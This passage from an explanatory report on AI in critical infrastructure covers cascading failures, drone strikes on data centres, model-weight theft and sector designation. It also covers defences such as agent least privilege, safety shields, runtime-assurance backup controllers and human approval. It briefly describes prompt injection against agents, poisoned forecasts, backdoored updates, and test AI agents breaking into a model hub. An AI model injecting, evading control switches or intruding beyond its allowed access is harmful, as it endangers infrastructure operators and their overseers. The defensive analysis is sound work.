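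Good security also reduces the attacker's expected payoff. If the chance of a successful attack on the supplier falls from 1% to 0.1%, the expected payoff drops from a gain of $480,000 to a loss of $1.77 million. But if the supplier then grows from 50 customers to 500, the payoff returns to $480,000. To keep deterring attackers, the supplier has to reduce the chance of a successful attack as fast as its customer base grows.

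There is no good evidence that AI suppliers are ten times as secure as the operators they serve. Using a secure supplier also doesn't remove the dangers at the operator's own plant, where an intruder can exploit a default password on a pump controller as easily as before.

### Cascades between sectors

A failure can cascade from one operator to others that have never used AI. Infrastructure researchers classify the links along which failures spread as physical, cyber, geographic or logical. A pump that needs electricity has a physical link to the grid, and a dispatcher who needs another company's data has a cyber link to that company. Power lines and fibre-optic cables that run along the same route have a geographic link, because a single storm can cut both. Logical links work through mechanisms such as prices and rules.

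Thapa and colleagues outline a cascade that starts with a poisoned demand forecast. The forecast is too low, so the grid operator schedules too little generation. As demand rises past supply, protective relays, which disconnect equipment to prevent damage, start cutting off parts of the grid. If one of the blacked-out districts contains a waterworks, the waterworks' pumps stop. A hospital with its own generator would still have lights, but it would lose water when the waterworks' tank ran dry. Spare generation, a backup generator at the waterworks or a fuller tank could stop the failure from spreading.

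How far a cascade spreads depends on how many further failures each one causes. If that number is r on average, and r is less than 1, a single failure leads to a total of

1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

failures, including itself. The total is 2 when r is 0.5 and 5 when r is 0.8, but 10 when r is 0.9. In a tightly connected region, a slightly greater dependence on other systems can double the damage. Real networks are less uniform than this, since losing a large power station matters more than losing a clinic.

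Thapa and colleagues identify several ways AI could make cascades worse. It links systems through software, and these links don't appear on maps of pipes and cables. Automated decisions can also spread a failure faster than people can intervene, whereas a physical cascade might take hours. Protective systems could contribute too. For example, an AI controller might disconnect a battery to protect it from a voltage drop, which would lower the voltage further and lead a neighbouring controller to do the same.

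AI also depends on the infrastructure it helps run, so a failure in one can worsen a failure in the other. ARI warns that if data centres disconnect unexpectedly during a grid disturbance, the loss of so much demand could destabilise a regional power system. A utility that runs its scheduling AI in one of those data centres could lose the AI during the disturbance, when it would be most useful.

Failures at shared suppliers can also cascade. During the CrowdStrike outage, several of the largest US laboratory companies had delays or couldn't process results, according to Tully and colleagues. Doctors who sent samples to those companies would have had to wait even if their own computers were working.

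There is little direct evidence about cascades that involve AI. Thapa and colleagues classed only 23 of the 226 sources in their August 2026 review as bearing on how failures spread between systems, compared with 157 on new capabilities for attack and defence (a source could count under more than one heading). They call the evidence on spread "comparatively sparse" and attribute this to how hard such cascades are to observe and validate. The counts measure what researchers have written about, so they don't show that cascades are rare.

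### Shared AI in finance

Banks could fail together through a shared supplier, similar models or a cascade, and one event could combine all three. Suppose several banks use trading models from different developers, and all the models misread a false news report as a sign that a company is about to default. The banks sell the company's bonds at the same time and the price drops. Funds that never saw the report then sell too, because their own models treat a falling price as a warning. An attacker who had bet against the bonds would profit without breaking into any bank's systems.

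Lenders have converged on similar methods of assessing credit before, and those methods failed without an attacker or a shared supplier. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the legal scholars Citron and Pasquale, who wrote that "converging methods of credit assessment failed spectacularly when macroeconomic conditions changed".

Financial authorities have published more about the adoption of AI than about institutions' reliance on the same models. In 2025 the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which brings together US financial regulators, warned that agencies and firms need to monitor "widespread" adoption of AI to manage threats from malicious actors and other unexpected risks. ARI, which quotes the warning, gives no figure for how many institutions depend on the same model.

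The ratings of cloud providers in the Bank of England and FCA's 2026 survey come closer, but each rating describes only one firm's dependence on its direct supplier. If 30 banks each buy fraud detection from a different company, and 20 of those companies use the same foundation model, no bank can see the concentration from its own contracts. A regulator could find it only by asking the suppliers which models they use and combining the answers.

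## AI providers and data centres as targets

A regulator that traced the models behind 30 banks' fraud detectors might find that most of them ran in a few data centres owned by a few companies. Those companies may have become infrastructure providers without intending to, because of how customers use their products. A day-long outage of an AI assistant would delay the work of some novelists who use it, but it could kill people if 300 hospitals also used the service to sort emergency calls and had no quick fallback.

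ARI reports that the US Food and Drug Administration uses AI to review drug applications and that the US armed forces have used it for real-time targeting in Iran. These examples don't establish that either institution relies on AI, since ARI doesn't report how they would manage without it.

The dependence is often indirect. A hospital might buy software from one company, which rents a model from a second, which runs the model in a third company's data centre. An attacker could reach the hospital through several parts of this chain:

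| Target | Who has most reason to attack it | What dependants could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre | Governments at war, saboteurs | The service for weeks or months, and any data stored only there |
| Running service | Extortionists, hacktivists, hostile governments | The service for hours or days, or the accuracy of its outputs |
| Model weights | Rival developers, foreign governments | Nothing at first, but later attacks become easier |
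| Distribution points for models and code | Criminals, foreign governments | The integrity of every copy downloaded after the tampering |

### Strikes on data centres

On 1 March 2026, after the US and Israel had attacked Iran, Iranian drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. AWS said that drones had "directly struck" two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that one landing nearby had damaged a third in Bahrain, according to WTOP News' *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). The sites' guards, fences and cameras keep out intruders but not drones.

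Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports disruptions at three large UAE banks, two payments firms and the ride-hailing company Careem. It also cites the Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, as calling the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale (very large) cloud provider. Smaller data centres had been attacked before. CEOBS's *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026) cites a Microsoft report that Ukrainian government data centres were among Russia's first cruise missile targets in 2022.

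AWS had designed its service to survive the loss of a site. It divides each of its regions into at least three availability zones, which have separate power and cooling and lie within 100 kilometres of each other. The design works well against ordinary faults, because a fault in one zone rarely has anything to do with a fault in another. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of three zones has a 1% chance of failing in a given month. If the failures are independent, the chance that two or more zones fail is

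3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%.

If a war raises each zone's chance of failing to 30%, the same calculation gives about 22%. The actual risk could be higher, because an enemy that has hit one zone can probably hit another.

AWS's Bahrain region lost one availability zone in March and a second in April, which took the whole region offline. On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in that region, or only in one of the three UAE zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). The Times of Israel's *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* quotes AWS as saying that the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand".

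Most customers lost much less than the damage to the buildings suggests. AWS began advising its customers in Bahrain to move after the first zone was damaged in March, and most had moved by the time the second failed. Customers of the Ukrainian hosting company MiroHost had no such time to move when a Russian attack destroyed its Kyiv data centre on 23 September 2026. Only about one in 20 was affected, however, because the company had already reserved computing capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia. Stokel-Walker describes the case in *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*, a Ukrainian version of his Scientific American article. As with the 2015 power cuts in Ukraine, having a fallback limited the harm.

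Iran attacked Bahrain again in July, and its Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's infrastructure there with cruise missiles. Nobody could independently verify the claim at the time (Altawell, 2026, *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*). Bloomberg later used European satellite images to confirm damage at two sites, but the images could not show how extensive it was (Clubic, *D'après les images satellite, l’Iran a bien détruit les data centers d’Amazon*). AWS's Bahrain region had been offline since April, so the July strikes may have interrupted few services, but they may have destroyed data that AWS still hoped to recover.

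Other governments have attacked data centres too. Strikes in the same war hit facilities inside Iran, according to DW's *Iran war highlights the vulnerabilities of AI data centers* (2026). In October, Ukrainian drones reportedly struck three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, and disrupted email, payments and navigation, according to Mint's *Decoded*. CEOBS cites a conservative count of 27 wartime attacks on data centres by 17 October 2026. Lithuanian officials blamed Russia for an attempted arson at a data centre in Vilnius on 18 October, but CEOBS thinks the arsonists were more likely targeting Starlink satellite equipment.

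The strikes in the Gulf partly support the premise that reliance increases an attacker's gains. The Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain site because AWS hosted US military work there. AWS declined to comment. If that was the reason, the military's use of the site endangered every other customer there. But the stated reason concerned cloud computing in general rather than AI specifically, and Iran may also have chosen data centres because they are large and cannot move. An Air Force contractor told DefenseScoop that classified government work stays in US-only facilities, so the strikes may have harmed banks more than they harmed the American military.

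### Interruptions to the running service

Software faults can interrupt service for far more customers than a drone strike, because a data centre mostly serves one region while customers on every continent may depend on the same software. These interruptions are usually shorter, though. An AWS outage in October 2025 affected much of the internet for about 15 hours, according to Halverson's *Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers highlight tech’s exposure*. The same month, an outage of Microsoft's Azure cloud disrupted the websites of Alaska Airlines, Costco and Starbucks.

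These outages are weak evidence of danger to essential services, because knowing which companies were affected does not show how much harm was done. An airline can fly while its website is down if its systems for crews, fuel and maintenance run elsewhere. If those systems use the same cloud as the website, the airline may have to ground its planes.

An extortionist who stopped an AI service would face the same limit as Change Healthcare's attackers, because customers would bear most of the harm. A hostile government would not face that limit, and it might prefer an integrity attack, which corrupts the service's outputs. An intruder who altered the running model, or the provider's standing instructions to it, could make thousands of customers' outputs wrong at once.

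The service can also become unreachable while the data centre is undamaged. ARI points out that backup power does not help if the fibre-optic links to customers are cut. It also warns that losing just 0.1% of the data packets sent between an AI cluster's machines can stall model training. This would delay the developer's next model, but hospitals using the current one might not notice.

### Theft of model weights

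A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. According to ARI, the most advanced models cost billions of dollars in data, computing and research to develop. Their weights are therefore attractive to rival developers and to governments that want the same capabilities.

Stealing the weights of a model that a hospital uses does the hospital no immediate harm, because the attacker copies the weights and leaves the original in place. But the attacker can later use the copy to privately rehearse ways to mislead the hospital's assistant, as with model extraction. The attacker can also use the copy for ordinary hacking, and the provider cannot monitor it for misuse or close the account.

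Some developers imitate a rival's model instead of stealing it, using a form of model extraction called distillation. In April 2026 the White House's science office described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems", according to ARI. A distilled model only approximates the original, so an attack rehearsed on the imitation may fail against the original.

### Tampering at distribution points

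Developers publish models and code on shared websites and marketplaces, and other companies install them from there. The altered version of Amazon Q Developer reached users this way. A criminal might tamper with a popular download to gain access to many companies at once, while a government might do it to reach one of them.

The harm from an altered AI model depends on how many organisations install it before somebody notices. Suppose 5,000 organisations use a model from one hub, and each day a different 40 of them install the latest update. If an attacker alters the update and the hub finds out after ten days, 400 organisations have the altered version. An attack that only takes the hub offline does much less harm, because installed copies keep working.

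In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, one of the most widely used hubs for models and datasets. The intrusion is good evidence that someone could breach such a hub, but poor evidence about attackers' incentives, since no criminal or foreign government had picked the target. To harm infrastructure, an intruder would also have to alter a model that a waterworks or hospital later installed.

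### Sabotage of a rival's AI project

Governments may also have a reason to attack AI developers that is unrelated to disrupting hospitals or banks. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that if one country seemed close to building AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would have reason to sabotage the project. They might begin with cyberattacks and, if those failed, strike the data centres. The paper argues that this threat is useful because it could deter countries from racing for dominance.

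The attacker in this argument gains by delaying a future model, not by interrupting a current service. The attack could still harm hospitals that rely on the developer's current models, if those models run in the same data centres where the developer trains new ones.

It is much less clear whether sabotage would work. The Yandex data centres that Ukraine struck housed three supercomputers with American processors, which Russia would struggle to replace because of export restrictions. But Mint describes the long-term effect on Russian AI as uncertain. Model weights are even harder to destroy than processors because a developer can keep copies in several countries. Most AWS customers in the Gulf recovered their data from elsewhere in a similar way.

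The threat of attack could also make AI projects harder to monitor. Since the Iranian strikes, the UAE has considered dispersing a major AI data-centre project and using underground, blast-resistant buildings, according to The Times of Israel. A government that can't tell how far a rival's project has progressed might strike when it is still years from success and start a war, or wait until it is too late for sabotage to work. Deterrence would also require the rival to know in advance which step would provoke an attack.

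### Data centres and the power grid

Data centres depend on the power grid, and the grid can depend on data centres for software and predictable electricity demand. ARI considers transmission, the long-distance movement of power, the weakest link in the supply to AI. It notes that most AI data centres have only short-term backup power, so damage to the specialised equipment that connects them to the grid could take one offline for months, even if its servers are undamaged.

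The danger in the other direction is the one ARI warned of, that many data centres will disconnect at the same moment. When the voltage on the grid dips, protective controls can switch a data centre to its own batteries and generators. This protects the computers, but the power stations are still producing electricity for customers that have disappeared. The surplus makes the stations' generators spin faster, which raises the grid's frequency. It rises at an initial rate of

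f₀ΔP / (2HS)

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the demand that disconnected, S is the capacity of the generators in operation, and H is the number of seconds for which their stored energy of rotation could supply that capacity.

Suppose a region has 20,000 MW of generators running at 60 hertz (Hz), with an inertia constant (H) of 4 seconds, and data centres using 2,000 MW disconnect together. The frequency starts to rise at 0.75 Hz a second. If a single 200 MW data centre disconnects, the frequency starts to rise at only 0.075 Hz a second, which gives the power stations' automatic controls ten times as long to reduce output. If the frequency rises too far, generators disconnect to protect themselves, which may turn the surplus into a shortage.

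Data centres are especially likely to cause such a jump because companies build them in clusters, where one voltage dip reaches many at once. The problem will probably grow, because their electricity use will more than double by 2030, according to a forecast cited by CEOBS.

An attacker could endanger the grid without touching a data centre. A fault on a power line could be enough, whether it came from sabotage or a storm. Each data centre's protection is sensible for its owner, but if they all respond to the fault in the same way, they shift the danger to the grid. This is a common-mode failure, even if the data centres have no AI model in common.

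### The argument for a new sector

In August 2026 ARI called on the US president to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector. Power, water, finance and information technology already have this status. Designation would give AI a lead federal agency, which would work with companies on security standards. ARI also wants AI companies to report serious incidents to the government, and wants intelligence agencies to share what they know about threats.

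ARI bases its case on four criteria that CISA proposed to Congress in 2021 for judging new sectors:

1. The sector's parts provide common functions. ARI defines the AI sector as model developers, the data centres that run AI, the makers of specialised chips, and the systems that deliver AI to customers.
2. Disruption would be debilitating. ARI points to the use of AI in government, defence, finance and energy, and to the few foundation models on which so many products rest.
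3. Existing rules do not manage the risks. No agency, in ARI's view, has authority over AI that matches the scale of its use.
4. The sector would benefit from coordination. ARI argues that companies guard their own property but can't defend the whole sector against foreign governments.

An AI provider has too little incentive to prevent outages when its customers bear most of the losses. Suppose that each day of outage costs the provider $5 million and its customers $50 million, and that a backup site costing $8 million a year would prevent one day of outage a year on average. The provider won't build the site because it would spend $8 million to save itself $5 million, even though the site would save the provider and its customers $55 million in total. Customers could agree to pay for the site, but a hospital three contracts away may not know that it depends on the provider.

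ARI's evidence for the second criterion is weaker. It cites a 2024 survey in which 64% of federal employees said they used AI applications several times a week or daily. But someone who uses a chatbot every day to tidy up emails could still work without it. ARI would need to show that essential functions fail when the AI does. The strikes on AWS are closer to such evidence because they disrupted banks, but the banks lost cloud computing, not necessarily AI.

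### Objections to designation

The objection with the clearest precedent is overlap with existing sectors. CISA had proposed evaluating space systems and the bioeconomy as possible sectors, but the president designated neither when he renewed the framework in 2024. According to ARI, officials said that a separate space sector did not make sense because space was already so ingrained in "many different sectors", and that the bioeconomy's risks were not distinctive enough.

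ARI replies that other agencies already regulated space, whereas nobody regulates AI on the necessary scale, and that data poisoning and the theft of weights have no parallel elsewhere. This answers the point about the bioeconomy better than the point about space. ARI argues for an AI sector because AI is embedded in nearly every other sector, but officials gave the same reason for not creating a space sector. ARI's definition also includes data centres, chip factories and some communication links and power equipment, so several agencies might supervise the same building. The government could instead give the agency responsible for information technology more staff who understand AI.

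The UK government avoided part of this problem in September 2024 by designating data centres, rather than AI, as critical national infrastructure. A data centre is easier to define because it has an address and an owner, and it matters to hospitals and banks whether or not it runs AI. But a policy aimed at buildings doesn't directly address the theft of model weights or tampering at a distribution hub.

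Designation would also impose costs, and uniform rules would take a larger share of revenue from small companies. If reporting and audits cost $2 million a year, a company with annual revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.02% of it on them, and one with $20 million would spend 10%. Small developers might leave the market and lose their customers to large ones, which would increase the concentration that ARI gives as a reason for designation.

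ARI suggests identifying "systemically important entities" and giving them priority for government resources and security standards. That could spare small companies most of the cost. It would also officially mark the largest providers as important. Cautious hospitals and utilities might buy from them for that reason, and the government would find it harder to let them fail. Regulators could offset this advantage by requiring these providers to make it easy for customers to leave.

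## Technical measures and what each one changes

An operator can protect its AI components without waiting for a government to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector. Most technical measures change only one or two of the quantities in the earlier formulas for attacker payoff and severity. A firewall, for example, makes an attack less likely to succeed, but it doesn't reduce the harm from a successful attack on a utility whose staff have forgotten how to schedule generators by hand.

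| What changes | Main measures |
|---|---|
| The attacker's chance of success | Network separation, least privilege for agents, robust models |
| Time to detection | Checks against physical laws, comparison with other sensors |
| Time to fallback | Automatic backup controllers, rehearsed manual operation |
| Number of operators hit | Different suppliers, staged updates, inventories |
| Worst physical outcome | Equipment that can't do serious damage whatever the software does |

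### The guidance of December 2025

The main official guidance on AI in OT is the document that CISA and its partners published on 3 December 2025. The nine agencies come from the United States (CISA, the NSA and the FBI), Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. BP and several security companies contributed, and following the advice is voluntary. It has four principles:

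1. Understand AI. Operators should learn how AI can fail in a plant, train staff to check its outputs, and agree with suppliers who is responsible for what.
2. Consider whether to use AI in OT at all. Operators should first ask whether an established technology would do the job. In the guidance's fictional generator example, the operator sets targets in advance, including 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. Operators should also protect their plant data and ask suppliers for the ability to switch off built-in AI.
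3. Establish governance and assurance. Operators should decide who answers for the AI, audit it, and test it on separate equipment before it goes anywhere near the live plant.
4. Build in oversight and failsafes. Operators should log what goes into and comes out of the AI, keep people involved in critical decisions, and plan how to bypass or replace the AI when it fails or someone attacks it.

The agencies want operators to push data out of the OT network to the AI, so that the AI has no permanent connection into the plant. They advise limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, and they say every process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual operation. They say language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions, because AI may be too unreliable for critical decisions and can hallucinate. In a press release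 about the guidance, NSA (2025) advised operators to adopt AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks.

The guidance gives no trial results or cost estimates for the measures it recommends, so evidence of how well they work has to come from other sources. The agencies also acknowledge that international technical standards for AI are mostly designed for office IT.

### Keeping attackers away from the AI

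A waterworks can copy its tank levels every minute to a server outside the OT network, where a forecasting model reads them. An attacker who takes over the model then has no connection to the pumps. The strictest version uses a data diode, a device whose hardware carries signals in only one direction, so an attacker with a stolen password still can't send signals back into the network.

The main drawback of one-way transfer is that the AI can't send anything back to the plant. Either a person has to enter its forecasts into the plant's systems, or the operator has to open a second, narrower route that needs its own protection. One-way transfer also doesn't stop false sensor readings from reaching the AI or staff from acting on a false forecast. CISA and its partners add that collecting operational data in one place creates a new risk, because attackers could use the data to plan more precise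 damage.

An AI agent needs a different kind of restriction, because it is useful only if it can act. Under the principle of least privilege, the operator gives it only the permissions its task requires. For example, a maintenance agent might be able to read repair records but not edit them, and prepare an order for a bearing but not place it. Thapa and colleagues call the wider approach "bounded deployment", which also includes isolating the system, keeping a way to undo the agent's changes and requiring human approval at certain points.

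The best evidence for such limits is the *NetInjectBench* experiment, in which a fixed rule outside the model blocked every unsafe action, while warnings in the prompt did not block them all. However, an agent that can't place orders saves less work, and somebody has to update the permissions as the agent's tasks change. An attacker can also still misuse whatever permissions remain. CISA and its partners recommend logging an AI's decisions under its own identity, so that investigators can distinguish them from the actions of staff and other machines.

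Operators can also limit how often an attacker gets to try. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) describe attacking machine-learning systems with millions of users. They seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even with full knowledge of the software and the models. They recommend that a system stop processing inputs and revealing its answers after receiving several wrong inputs.

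In the earlier prompt injection example, each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, so an attacker who made 200 attempts had a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Locking the attacker out after ten attempts would reduce that chance to about 5%, but only if the system can recognise failed attempts and link them to one source. An attacker could also trigger a lockout to block legitimate messages, for instance by sending suspicious messages in a supplier's name until the agent stops reading the supplier's genuine ones.

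### Making the model harder to fool

In adversarial training, developers attack a model while they are training it and teach it to give the right answer anyway. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, measured the cost in ordinary accuracy for 186 image classifiers published up to 2024. He compared most of them with a model of the same or a similar design that had ordinary training. The figures below are averages:

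| Image test | Models | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack | Ordinary accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, weaker attack | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds) | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 |
| ImageNet (1,000 kinds) | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 |

The best model on the first test did much better than average, with 93.6% accuracy on ordinary images and 75.3% under attack. About half of the comparisons used a similar design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. Among exact matches alone, the average loss ranged from 4 to 14 points across the four tests.

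These results make robust models a worse bargain than they appeared in the calculation by Raff and colleagues, who assumed that a robust model would do as well on attacks as on ordinary inputs. Let B be the share of attacks that it actually withstands. In the notation used earlier, the two models then cost the same when

cₙ(1 − q)z = cₐqB.

The left side is the extra cost of ordinary errors, and the right side is the saving from attacks that fail. The hypothetical model described earlier makes one decision a day and faces an attack once in ten years. If robust training lowered its accuracy by 8.5 points and let it withstand 46.7% of attacks, as on ImageNet, an error caused by an attack would have to cost more than 600 times as much as an ordinary error for the training to save money. If an ordinary error cost $10,000, the attack would have to cost over $6 million. An attack on a power grid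 could cost that much. However, the ImageNet figures are for image classifiers, and a demand forecaster may gain or lose more from robust training.

The tests also cover only attackers who make small changes to an image. Evtimov and colleagues argue that most real attackers can't make such precise changes and have no reason to keep their changes small. Defences that scored well have repeatedly failed against attackers who knew how the defences worked.

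Certified robustness addresses that last problem with a mathematical proof that no change up to a given size in a model's input can alter its output by more than a given amount. The arithmetic for the simple forecaster described earlier is such a proof. If no temperature is wrong by more than two degrees, the resulting forecast error can't exceed 240 MW. The operator could cover attacks of that size by keeping 240 MW of generation in reserve.

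Such proofs are much harder for large neural networks. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, explain that formal verification scales very poorly to large general-purpose models, and that even specifying correct behaviour is hard. They recommend surrounding the model with simpler parts that engineers can verify.

### Noticing a wrong output sooner

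Operators can use physical laws to check an AI system without understanding how it works. If a waterworks' meters show 500 cubic metres of water an hour entering a tank and 300 leaving it, the tank should gain 200 cubic metres an hour. If the level reading that the AI uses shows a gain of only 50, a meter or the level sensor is wrong, or the tank is leaking, and staff have a reason to investigate.

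A check that tests whether readings agree with one another will pass false readings that are consistent. Liu, Ning and Reiter defeated a check in power grids that had the same weakness. To work, the check needs at least one reading that the attacker can't change. Evtimov and colleagues similarly recommend combining different kinds of input, which makes an attack harder to construct. They also found that objects designed to fool a vision system often worked in only some frames of a video, so answers that change from frame to frame may be a sign of an attack.

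Staff may ignore a check that raises too many false alarms. CISA and its partners advise operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real problems. Suppose a detector examines one schedule a day, catches 95% of corrupted schedules and wrongly flags 2% of good ones. If one schedule in 1,000 is corrupted, about 95% of the detector's alarms are false. A utility that shut down its AI at every alarm would shut it down unnecessarily about seven times a year.

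Operators can also check an action before it takes effect. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) built a "safety shield" for an AI controller that had learned to run a simulated grid by trial and error. The shield simulates the result of each action the AI proposes and substitutes a safer action if any power line would exceed its limit.

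On a small test grid, the controller kept the power flowing for an average of 188 out of 200 time steps with the shield and 164 without it. When a power line failed, the unshielded controller lasted fewer than 50 steps on average. A version that combined the shield with a two-level controller consistently reached the end of the test.

Random actions that had passed a safety check, or shield, kept the grid running for only 102 steps. This suggests that a series of actions can bring down a grid even if each one looks safe, so an attacker who controlled the AI might still do harm using actions the shield allows. Malik tested failed power lines but not attacks, and the shield's predictions would be less accurate on a real grid than in a simulation.

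### Backup controllers that take over automatically

Runtime assurance lets a plant use an AI controller that nobody has proved safe. The usual design, Simplex, combines the AI controller, a simpler backup controller that engineers have verified, and a switch that transfers control to the backup before the plant becomes unsafe. *GURU* (2026), which applies the design to AI agents in engineering, traces it to a 2001 paper and cites later work on aircraft and spacecraft.

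The switch has to act while the backup can still recover. Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, worked out when that is for a microgrid, a small local grid with its own solar panels, battery and diesel generator. They used a function h of the grid's voltages and currents that is negative in every unsafe state. They proved that while the backup is in control, h can't fall from a positive value to a negative one. The switch therefore hands over control if

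ĥ(x, u) − λ(u) ≤ 0

where x is the grid's present state, u is the action that the AI proposes, ĥ is the predicted value of h one step later, and λ is the largest possible error in that prediction. It also hands over if the grid is so close to the edge of its operating range that it could leave that range within one step.

Damare and colleagues then attacked the AI, a neural network that kept the solar panels' voltage within 3% of its target. Starting from 100,000 possible states of the grid, they found 19 harmful inputs across three versions of the microgrid. All 19 pushed the voltage outside that range when the neural network had sole control, but none did when the backup could take over.

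The backup was slower than the neural network. In the simplest version of the microgrid, it took 102 milliseconds to bring the voltage to its target, compared with 68. But it was rarely needed, and after an attack it handed control back in less than a tenth of a second on average. In a test with a controller that kept raising the voltage, the switch intervened only about 9 milliseconds before the voltage would have passed the limit.

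Runtime assurance restricts the AI more when the backup is weak, because the AI may operate only in conditions from which engineers have proved that the backup can recover. A cautious proof also narrows those conditions. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) widens them for mobile robots by giving the switch several backups to choose from. An operator would have to verify each backup, and do so again if the equipment changed.

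The proof also assumes that the switch receives accurate data on the state of the plant. If the switch reads the same falsified sensor as the AI, it may never act. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains that a backup is less likely to share the AI's faults if it uses a different algorithm or different sensors.

Runtime assurance can't stop an attack that keeps the system within safe limits, such as the one that made the utility run generators it didn't need.

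### Rehearsed manual operation

Suppose the utility in the extortion example practises manual scheduling until its fallback takes two days to start instead of ten. An outage of the AI now costs $4 million instead of $20 million. A criminal who can extract a quarter of that gets $1 million, so the expected payoff is

0.1 × $1,000,000 − $100,000 − $20,000 = −$20,000

compared with +$380,000 before. The margin is thin, though. If AI tools reduced the criminal's costs from $100,000 to $80,000, the attack would break even again.

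The same practice reduces the harm from the earlier integrity attack, which cost the utility $300,000 a day until staff noticed it:

| | Detection after 30 days | Detection after 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-day fallback | $29 million | $20.9 million |
| Two-day fallback | $13 million | $4.9 million |

The faster fallback saves $16 million, and detection after three days instead of 30 saves another $8.1 million. The utility needs both to bring the loss below $5 million.

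At the 4% yearly chance of attack assumed earlier, the two-day fallback reduces the expected loss from $1.16 million a year to $520,000. Drills and extra staff would therefore pay for themselves against this attack alone if they cost less than $640,000 a year. With the fallback in place, faster detection would be worth up to another $324,000 a year.

A written procedure would not achieve this unless staff had tried it. In a useful drill, the staff who would be on shift in an emergency run the plant without the AI's outputs, and the operator times how long they take to start. A mistake could cause the outage that the drill was meant to prevent, so an operator might begin in a simulator, then move to the live plant in a season when demand is low.

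### Whether human approval works

The agencies' advice to keep a person in the loop works only if that person has enough time to act. The neural network in the microgrid experiment made more than 300 decisions a second, and when the voltage was rising towards its limit, staff would have had about 9 milliseconds to object. Thapa and colleagues call this the "speed-oversight gap". A person can't approve each decision at that speed, but engineers can decide in advance which voltages are safe and let an automatic switch enforce the limits.

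Fast detection may not help much, even when events unfold over minutes. Thapa and colleagues propose measuring the whole time from the start of a problem to its containment, including the time to confirm an alert, find someone with the authority to act, and check that the action worked. Suppose software detects a dangerous pump setting in one second, but staff take 10 minutes to confirm it, 15 to reach a manager and 15 to correct it. A detector ten times faster would still leave the plant in danger for about 40 minutes. Letting the shift operator act without the manager would cut that to about 25 minutes.

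A day-ahead schedule leaves hours for review, so the main danger there is automation bias. In the earlier example, staff checked all 1,000 of an assistant's monthly recommendations and caught 90% of the errors, so about one wrong action a month got through. If staff come to trust the assistant and catch only half the errors, about five get through. Checking all 1,000 recommendations at five minutes each would also take 83 hours a month.

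Human approval of an AI's recommendations is most useful for slow, infrequent and serious decisions, such as disconnecting a major power line, and only if staff have another source to check against. An operator could test whether staff catch errors by occasionally inserting a recommendation known to be wrong and blocking it before it reaches any equipment. CISA and its partners also recommend human involvement because it keeps staff in practice for emergencies, but staff get that practice only if they assess the recommendations themselves instead of approving them automatically.

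### Limiting how many operators fail together

Suppose the 50 operators that shared one AI supplier split equally between two unrelated suppliers, each with a 2% yearly chance of compromise. On average, one operator a year still fails. But the chance that all 50 fail together falls from 2% to 0.04%, while the chance that exactly 25 fail is about 3.9%.

The split also makes each supplier a less attractive target. The attacker who expected to gain $480,000 by attacking a supplier with 50 customers would lose

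0.01 × 25 × $5,000,000 − $2,000,000 − $20,000 = −$770,000

by attacking one with 25. However, smaller suppliers may have less money for security. If the attacker's chance of success rose from 1% to 2%, the expected gain would return to $480,000. Shorter fallbacks are a more dependable deterrent here. If every operator could recover in two days, each ransom would fall to $1 million, and even an attack on a supplier with 50 customers would lose $1.52 million on average.

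Engineers in the nuclear industry have long used different designs to protect against shared faults. According to *GURU*, the industry's experience with digital controls shows that the main risk of simultaneous failure comes from software faults shared by every identical copy. To get the same protection with AI, operators would need to find out whether two suppliers build on the same foundation model, and even unrelated models may make the same mistakes. Using two systems within one plant also costs more, because staff have to learn and maintain both.

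Suppliers can release updates in stages so that a bad update reaches fewer operators. If five of the 50 operators receive an update a day before the others, a fault that stops the software at once will affect only those five. A hidden backdoor could still reach all 50, because nothing would go wrong until the attacker used it. Delaying updates also leaves the other operators exposed for longer to any flaw the update fixes.

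An inventory of models and data shortens the response after a supplier discovers a compromise. If a utility loses $300,000 a day and takes a week to find out that its scheduler contains the corrupted model, it loses $2.1 million in that week. Thapa and colleagues describe a developing standard for such inventories, the AI bill of materials, which lists a system's components and where they came from. Digital signatures can also prove that nobody has changed a file since its supplier signed it.

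Thapa and colleagues point out that neither a signature nor an inventory shows that a model behaves safely. If an intruder at the manufacturer replaced the model before the company signed the update, the signature would be valid and the inventory accurate. The utility would still need to test the model and keep an earlier version it could restore.

### Removing the worst outcome

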